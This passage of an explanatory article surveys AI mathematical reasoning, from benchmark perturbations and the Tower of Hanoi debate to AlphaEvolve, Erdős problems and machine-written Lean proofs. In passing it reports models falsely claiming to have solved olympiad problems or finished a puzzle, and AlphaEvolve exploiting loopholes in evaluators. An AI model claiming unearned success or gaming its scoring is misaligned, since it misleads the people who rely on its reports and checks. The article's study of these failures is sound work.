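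Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test Mirzadeh's team used treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when it is an estimate from a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues dispute this, but they concede that the differences they found would not be statistically significant under the alternative test.

Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems with remarks like this, GPT-4o scored 63%, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 93% to 77%.

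Some of these questions are badly worded. One asks how much more a customer's loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left the donated items out of the sum. The official answer includes them, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions the donation at all. Nobody could defend the kiwi answer this way. Even there, the deduction is fine given the assumption that small kiwis don't count. The error is in interpreting the question, and a proof checker can't detect that either.

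The same experiment suggests that reasoning models handled longer problems much better. When Mirzadeh's team added two relevant clauses to each problem, Gemma2-9B's score dropped to 42%, while o1-preview scored 94%.

### Proofs for the 2025 US olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, whereas school arithmetic requires only a correct answer. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on published solutions. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced judges marked every solution. The best model, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Three others averaged between 8 and 10.3, and none of the remaining seven averaged more than 2.

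When the models failed to solve an olympiad problem, they almost always claimed that they had solved it, whereas people usually know when they haven't. The notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3. The models called essential steps "trivial" and skipped them, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued. One mistake seems to come directly from training that rewards a single final answer. When a problem asked for all whole numbers k with a certain property, the model QwQ worked out that every even k has it, but gave 2 as its final answer.

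Models were also poor judges of these proofs. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, OpenAI's o3-mini gave QwQ's work 23.8 points, while the human judges gave it 1.2. This is one more reason to discount olympiad results that only another model has graded.

The weakness at writing proofs didn't last, as the gold-medal scores at the international olympiad in July 2025 showed. But olympiad scores don't measure whether a system admits failure. Admitting failure matters more on an open problem, where there is no official solution and a confident false proof can waste weeks of an expert's time.

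### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely publicised of these experiments used puzzles instead of mathematics. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore L(n) = 2L(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

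In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks accuracy dropped to zero. As the puzzles got harder, the models reasoned for longer at first, but near the point of failure they reasoned for less time, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The Apple team concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning ability.

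*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures by the model. The Apple team later removed them. They note that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

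Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limit. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But twelve disks need only about 41,000, and eight need about 2,550. Lawsen replies that models stop early to keep their answers short, and he quotes one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This explains an incomplete list better than it explains an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

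Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so it never had to write a long list. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling even with four disks and often repeating legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

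On River Crossing, however, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The solution takes 197 crossings, but it repeats one simple procedure in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across a pair at a time. Two pairs don't fit in a boat for three, so the solver has to split pairs up without breaking the rule, and Gemini had the most trouble with just four or five pairs. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats growth in solution length as one of three properties that limit what a model can learn, along with the number of available moves and how local their effects are.

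### How errors compound

The failures on long puzzles seem to support a simple argument. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the solution, its chance of completing ten disks is

0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 0.003%. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per move gives only about 36%, and twenty disks would need more than a million moves. If this applied to mathematics, long proofs would be out of reach for any model with even a small error rate.

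*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model without reasoning training that tried the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23 and made more after that. At step 63, its output stated that it had finished.

The argument assumes that the model never recovers. Dziri and colleagues have a more general version that makes this explicit. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step, c the chance of getting back on track after a mistake, and sₙ the chance of being on track after n steps. Then

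sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

If c is 0, sₙ is (1 − ε)ⁿ and shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and her colleagues take c to be far smaller than ε, because they are thinking of recovery by luck. A model that rereads its work and corrects half of its outstanding mistakes at each step has c = 0.5. With ε = 0.01, it is on track about 98% of the time, however many steps it takes. The model must make these corrections before it writes the final answer, and a long chain of reasoning allows it to.

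Checking each step helps in a similar way. Suppose a checker catches 99 of every 100 wrong moves and the model retries them. The error rate per move falls from 1% to about 0.01%, and the chance of completing ten disks rises from 0.003% to about 90%. Lean's kernel rejects every invalid step, so the length of a formal proof isn't an obstacle in itself, provided the model can find each next step in a reasonable number of tries.

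The original argument also doesn't match the Apple results very closely. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would have a 73% chance of solving the five-disk puzzle, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Claude also went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks, though it managed more than 100 moves with ten. A fixed error rate can't produce both patterns. When the Apple team removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, the model failed slightly earlier, so its mistakes did not come only from random sampling.

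A model can also avoid most of the steps by writing a program. This one, in the language Python, solves the puzzle for any number of disks:

```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The model has to get five lines of code right, and a computer carries out the 1,023 moves. Lawsen asked several models for such a program for fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves. The models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

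Shojaee's team replies that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. They compare a model with tools to a student who uses software in an exam on integration. The objection is fair if the question is what a model can do unaided, but it is weaker for research, where mathematicians use paper, computers and one another's results without this counting against their theorems.

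### Newer models, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a test that models can't pass by recall. Each problem has a randomly generated hidden formula. Each term in the formula is a product of certain input bits, and the output is 1 if the sum of the terms is odd and 0 if it is even. The model receives the terms found so far and a batch of examples, and has to find the next term.

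Suppose the known terms are v₁v₂ and v₂v₃, the inputs v₁ to v₄ are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 0. The known terms equal 1 and 0, so the missing term must be 1 to make the total even. All the bits in it must then be 1, so it can't include v₃, which is 0. Other examples eliminate more bits until one term remains.

A problem's depth is the number of terms already known. The models always received the correct earlier terms, so their past mistakes couldn't accumulate. Their chance of finding the next term still collapsed as depth increased, at lower depths for small models than for the leading ones. A deeper problem has more known terms to cancel in every example, so even one step requires a long calculation. Koplow and colleagues did not see this collapse when the models could write and run code, even in small models.

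*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested plain deduction in eight recent models. Prolog is a programming language made of facts and rules. For example, a rule might be that p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold. Proving p(a, b) then requires proving q(b, a) and s(a), perhaps with further rules. The models had to decide whether a given statement was provable. Half of the statements were provable, and the researchers made the other half unprovable by altering one necessary fact, so guessing scores 50%.

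All the models did well when the longest chain had only a few rules, but most were close to guessing when it had more than ten. GPT-5.5 did best, though its accuracy fell to 67% at a depth of 20, and Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance at 22. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a second.

"Depth 22" understates the work, because every rule branches and the whole program runs to about 62,000 tokens. Every fact in it is necessary, so a model that overlooks one will conclude that the statement is unprovable. If a program had 1,000 facts and a model missed each with probability 0.1%, the model would recognise only 37% of the provable statements but correctly reject nearly all the unprovable ones, for an overall accuracy of about 68%. The models tested did answer "unprovable" more often as the problems grew. They were also often right for the wrong reason. At depth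 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements but identified the altered fact in only 34 of those cases.

In a smaller experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated the effects of proof depth and program length, and found that both made the task harder. Four open models looked up a single fact correctly 99% of the time in a very short program, but only about 86% in one of 2,600 tokens. In programs of that length, their accuracy fell to 68% when the proof was ten rules deep. The models could write at most 64,000 to 82,000 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher limit might have helped. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

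These results show that recent models don't carry out deduction as reliably as a program does. The models may still be able to do mathematics, since people would also lose their place in 62,000 tokens of meaningless symbols. Published proofs are usually shorter, and mathematicians divide them into lemmas that they can check separately.

### Whether training adds ability

Researchers can test whether training with verifiable rewards adds new abilities by comparing models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Shojaee's team, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models and the ordinary models they were trained from converge to the same pass@k when k is large. If the ordinary model can already solve the same problems occasionally, the training seems to have added only reliability.

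Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models and ordinary models scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when both could use the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 questions from the AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions. The larger lead could mean that reasoning models have more of an advantage on harder problems, or that the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2025 questions may not have been harder. The team also tested the models on puzzles, which are cleaner evidence because the team controlled their difficulty. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed on the hardest ones however many tokens they used.

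The distinction matters less than it seems for long problems, because training can make a proof practical to find even when no single step is new. In the earlier example of a twenty-step proof, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the number of attempts needed from about a million to about eight.

Reliability doesn't help if the proof needs an idea the model never generates. The idea would have to come from practice on other problems, from something the model has read, or from a person.

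### Reasoning outside mathematics

None of this shows how far mathematical ability carries over to other subjects. In November 2026, after a mathematician working with Claude had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the newsletter Understanding AI suggested that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also suggested that mathematical ability might carry over to AI research, some of which resembles mathematical optimisation.

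Models can complete long chains of steps if something detects their mistakes along the way. Mathematics and programming have unusually good ways to do this, which is a reason to expect uneven results across fields. Shojaee's team makes a similar point about its own puzzles, where a simulator can check every move. A wedding planner can check that the guests fit in the room, but has no quick test of whether two relatives will get on at the same table, so a mistake there may go unnoticed until it is too late to correct.

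Other practical questions are closer to mathematics, such as whether someone has complied with a policy. Al-Negheimish and her colleagues rewrote one of their Prolog problems as a question of this kind without changing its logic. A model could avoid losing track of the rules in a long rulebook by translating them into Prolog and letting the interpreter do the deduction. Someone would still have to check that the translation matched the rules, because the interpreter would also apply any mistranslated rules.

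## 2025 to August 2026: The first open problems solved

For some open problems, a short program can check a proposed answer even though nobody knows how to find the best one. The kissing number problem, for example, is to find the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is six. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but a program can take a list of centres and quickly confirm that no two spheres overlap. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system for problems of this type and reported an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, a new record.

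### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve uses language models to edit computer programs, and it keeps the edits that lead to better answers:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that gives each result a numerical score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best-scoring programs so far and shows them to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
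3. The model edits them to produce new programs.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each new program for a fixed time, and the evaluator scores what it produces.
5. The programs with the highest scores become the starting material for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* why AlphaEvolve edits programs instead of the spheres themselves. Asking a language model for a change takes far longer than testing one arrangement, so they usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for arrangements. Each program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best arrangement so far, during which it could try millions of candidates. In another mode, a program has to give an answer for every size of the problem, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but people can sometimes read the winning program as a general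 construction.

The method needs a score because it has no other way to choose which programs to keep. The score should also reward near misses. If the score is the number of spheres and any overlap counts as total failure, an arrangement of 594 spheres with one tiny overlap scores no better than a random heap, even though it is nearly valid. A score that falls gradually as the overlap grows avoids this, and Georgiev's team found that a similar change helped with a problem about touching cylinders. An equivalent for Goldbach's conjecture is hard to see, since there is no obvious way to score a partial proof.

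A search for examples also can't prove that no better example exists. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 are possible, but failing to find 594 doesn't rule them out. AlphaEvolve can also exploit flaws in a carelessly designed evaluator. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve may find one that dips below zero between them. The team saw several loopholes of this sort.

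### The test on 67 problems

Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, with Adam Zsolt Wagner and Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight. Some of the problems already had complete solutions, so the most it could do was match them. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two, and its users often weren't experts in that field.

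AlphaEvolve still depended heavily on its users. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but AlphaEvolve did much better when the user knew the subject. In one experiment, the team wanted to make Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite version of the plane, as small as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only fairly large ones. When the team told it that a certain smaller size was possible, but not how to reach it, it made rapid progress and eventually reached that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months refining what they asked for. These results therefore belong with problems solved under human direction, even though no person wrote the winning programs.

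Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. But it can also turn up things its users weren't looking for. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians asked it for pairs of permutations that maximise a certain measure of complexity. When the number of items was a power of two, AlphaEvolve's program became very short, and the group realised that it described enormous higher-dimensional cubes that nobody had noticed in 50 years.

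### Erdős problems: found in print, routine and new

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. In September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. The problems range from famous conjectures to questions that nobody had thought about for decades.

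In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that his site listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the announcement. Finding the papers was still useful. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic" at finding references that ordinary academic search engines miss.

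Real solutions followed, but many were routine. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure until the website publicised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. People may not have found these solutions earlier simply because nobody had tried. An agent that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean resolved nine, or about 2.5%. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled, because some statements covered just one part or variant of a problem.

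*Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (Alexeev, Putterman et al., April 2026) presents solutions to five Erdős problems by an internal OpenAI model. The researchers then gave each problem to ChatGPT-5.4 Pro five times. It solved one problem all five times and a second problem once, with a slightly weaker result, and failed on the other three. Six successes in 25 attempts is a respectable rate, but the problems weren't a random selection, because the internal model had already solved all five.

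Bloom puts AI's solutions to three other problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183 on his site, in a different category. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. Even for such problems, it can be hard to decide how new a solution is, because nearly every proof uses techniques that somebody else invented.

### First Proof

It can also be hard to tell how much of the work a model did. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method takes larger steps downhill if its recent steps have been large, and nobody had proved that it always settles at the minimum instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back in. He proved a simplified version after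 about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder covered the result in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

The First Proof project tried to test this more carefully, using solved but unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten in February 2026, along with encrypted answers, and the organisers released the solutions a week later. Quanta Magazine reports that AI models solved over half of the problems "with varying levels of autonomy". *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the results or set rules for how people should work on the questions.

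For the second batch, the organisers themselves ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are code that organises the work of publicly available models. One harness was from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions without knowing their source, with two or three referees for each. Much as for a journal, they judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, though not necessarily all from the same system.

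The answers to First Proof's problems weren't online, and the second batch was run under controlled conditions, which removes two of the usual doubts. But the organisers chose problems with fairly short proofs.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among n points in a plane. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry has thought about this problem. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer.

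A square grid with spacing 1 has nearly 2n such pairs. Erdős did better with a finer grid. In a grid of whole numbers, each point away from the edge has 12 grid points at distance 5. Four are straight up, down, left or right, and eight are reached by moving 3 in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances, so there are about 6n pairs. A distance of 65 gives 36 neighbours and about 18n pairs, but the grid must be larger for most points to be far enough from the edge.

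The best version of this construction has

n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit distances for some constant c. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nothing does substantially better, so that for every ε > 0 the maximum is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound anyone has proved, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). OpenAI's model showed that the conjecture is false. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

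### The idea of the construction

The construction is easier to follow if the grid point (a, b) is written as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and the fraction

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

has length 1. Adding it to a point therefore moves the point by exactly 1. The prime 13 factors in a similar way. Each such prime offers three choices, since one can include its fraction, include the fraction upside down, or leave it out. With k primes there are 3ᵏ combinations, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 4 × 3ᵏ numbers of length 1. For 5 and 13 that makes 36, the same 36 neighbours as before.

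Each new prime p triples the number of neighbours, but the grid must also become p times finer, which multiplies the number of points by p². Since the primes keep getting larger, the number of points grows much faster than the number of neighbours, which is why Erdős's exponent falls to 1.

OpenAI's model found a way to get more choices without using ever larger primes, by enlarging the number system. One can add further roots, such as √5, to the numbers a + bi. In a larger system, a single prime may break into more factors. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof that uses only the prime 101, in number systems where it splits into f pairs of factors and f can be as large as one likes. The argument then has four main steps:

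1. **Many numbers of length 1.** Each pair of factors offers k + 1 choices, for a whole number k that one can fix in advance, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations. The factors may be "ideals", which behave like numbers under multiplication but don't always correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into h classes, where h depends on the number system. At least (k + 1)^f / h of the combinations must be in the same class, and comparing those with one another produces that many genuine numbers of length 1.
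2. **A finite set of points.** The enlarged system has infinitely many numbers in any small disc, so the proof has to select some of them. Every number has f versions, which come from changing the signs of the added roots, as a + b√5 changes to a − b√5. The proof keeps only numbers whose versions all lie within a distance R of a chosen centre.
3. **Points that stay inside.** In the systems the proof uses, a number that has length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. Adding it moves every version by exactly 1. A point within R − 1 of the centre in every version therefore stays within R, and has a neighbour in the set for each number found in step 1.
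4. **Comparing the growth.** The set has at most A^f points for some constant A. Even after allowing for the edges, the average number of neighbours is at least B^f for some constant B > 1. But B^f is the same as (A^f)^ε if ε = log B / log A. The number of unit distances is therefore at least about n^(1+ε), and ε stays the same however large f becomes.

Step 4 works only if h, and a related measure of how spread out the number system is, don't grow too fast as f increases. In most families of number systems, they grow too fast. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of number systems in which this growth is limited, and mathematicians already knew how to make a chosen prime split at every level of such a tower. One can then choose k large enough for the numbers in step 1 to outweigh the losses.

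The simplified proof gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin, who co-wrote the proof, later raised the exponent to 1.014114. Even n^0.014114 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 2 × 10²¹, so a configuration showing the improvement would have too many points to draw. The new exponent is still far below the upper bound of 4/3.

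### Checking the proof and judging it

The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. OpenAI asked outside experts to check it. One of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, says he was soon convinced. Alon, Bloom, Litt and six other mathematicians then published their own complete proof. The original used many primes, but Sawin noticed that one was enough. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suggests that checking went smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Somebody later formalised the result in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof is 18 pages long and the formal one 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

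Experts had good reasons for missing the construction. Most believed the conjecture, so they tried to prove it. Sawin points out that someone looking for a counterexample would naturally have fixed one number system and taken more and more points from it. Any system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there seems to be no reason to try larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such arguments are hard to keep track of and often fail. OpenAI's model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample and tried a very wide range of ideas.

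Timothy Gowers calls this the first famous open problem that AI solved with no human intervention beyond posing it, and says he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He had at first misheard and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next day that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine doing that by trying many things until it got lucky.

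Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits of information and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, since the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible hints. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, though a surprising one. He guesses that the unit distance problem needs a fairly short list of hints, and that a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need a much longer one. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and he also expects AI to solve many problems that are harder to explain away.

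Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. That seems plausible, but nobody had a reason to do so. This suggests that AI's advantage here came partly from spending effort on an unpopular idea and drawing on two fields that few people know equally well. Wood also notes that one success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong.

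There is some evidence that other models could also have solved the problem. After the announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave it to a team of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model and produced a 22-page draft. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false and which problem was worth the computation, and OpenAI's model had neither advantage.

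### Three announcements from the summer of 2026

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map must have a polynomial inverse.

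Alpöge's counterexample is in three dimensions, so it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. A counterexample of this kind is easy to check by computing the determinant exactly and then, for instance, finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. But a professional mathematician was using the model, so the result is weaker evidence than the unit distance proof of what AI can do without direction.

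On 1 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them from Erdős. One result was a better upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, which a search for examples can't prove. OpenAI put the total cost at about $2,000, using the prices of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra turned out to cost about twice as much per token. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the total should also include failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. If OpenAI had spent $200 on each of nine unsolved problems for every one solved, the ten results would have cost ten times as much.

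Anthropic also described a run that August in which an employee without specialist training in mathematics told a model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model worked for a day and a half, directed 60 subagents, tried 650 ideas and wrote 31 million tokens. The model did not prove the hypothesis, which stayed open until November, but two of Anthropic's mathematicians confirmed the results it did reach, and these were later formalised in Lean. The run shows that a model can organise its own work for a day and a half, but the difficulty of its results can't be judged from the news report, which doesn't identify them.

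### FrontierMath Erdős

Announcements like these report successes but not how many problems were tried. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, fixes the list of problems in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom write that Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

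A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance or internet access. It can write and run programs and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate checker then checks that the submission proves the exact statement required, using only the permitted axioms.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Problem 126 is about the sums made by adding n different whole numbers in pairs. Astra proved that, as n grows, the number of different primes dividing at least one of these sums eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. For problem 74, it found a counterexample to a conjecture about infinite graphs. The two solutions cost $247 and $218 and took about 16 and 15 hours.

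Astra's budget was larger than planned because Epoch AI had to estimate its prices before OpenAI published them. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run it disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this result because it cost more than the limit. The conjecture, the first problem on Bloom's list, is about sets of numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can't be smaller than that of the powers of two by more than a constant factor, and Astra showed that it can.

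Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, or about 7%. It failed on 56 of the others in 172 completed attempts. It solved two problems easily every time, solved three with luck, and seemed unable to solve most of the rest at these budgets. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, though some of that money was spent solving the same problems again. Even the higher figure is modest for a result that specialists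 had sought for decades. But a mathematician who wanted one particular problem from this list solved would probably not have got a solution from Astra.

The score may underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model had to formalise its proof as well as find it. A model that discovered the unit distance construction would have had little chance of writing 1.2 million lines of Lean for $300. The selection of problems also made the test hard, because companies and hobbyists had been trying AI on Bloom's list for months and had probably already solved many of the problems that were easy for AI.

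According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%.

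## How machine-written proofs are checked

Epoch AI could score FrontierMath Erdős without asking a mathematician to read any proofs, because the models had to write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Most claimed proofs still need human readers, and experts can take far longer to check one than an AI system takes to write it.

Even before AI could write proofs, mathematicians had produced some that referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with very large computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales had meanwhile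 started a project to write a formal version that software could check, and his team finished it in August 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

Mathematicians build theorems on other theorems, so even a 1% doubt about each one compounds. If a result depends on 100 others, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%.

Proofs can be hard for referees to check even when they involve no computer calculations. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when one asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The published proof has 129 pages.

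AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to check by reading every line. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof with 13 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read it. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was longer, at about 17 million lines.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

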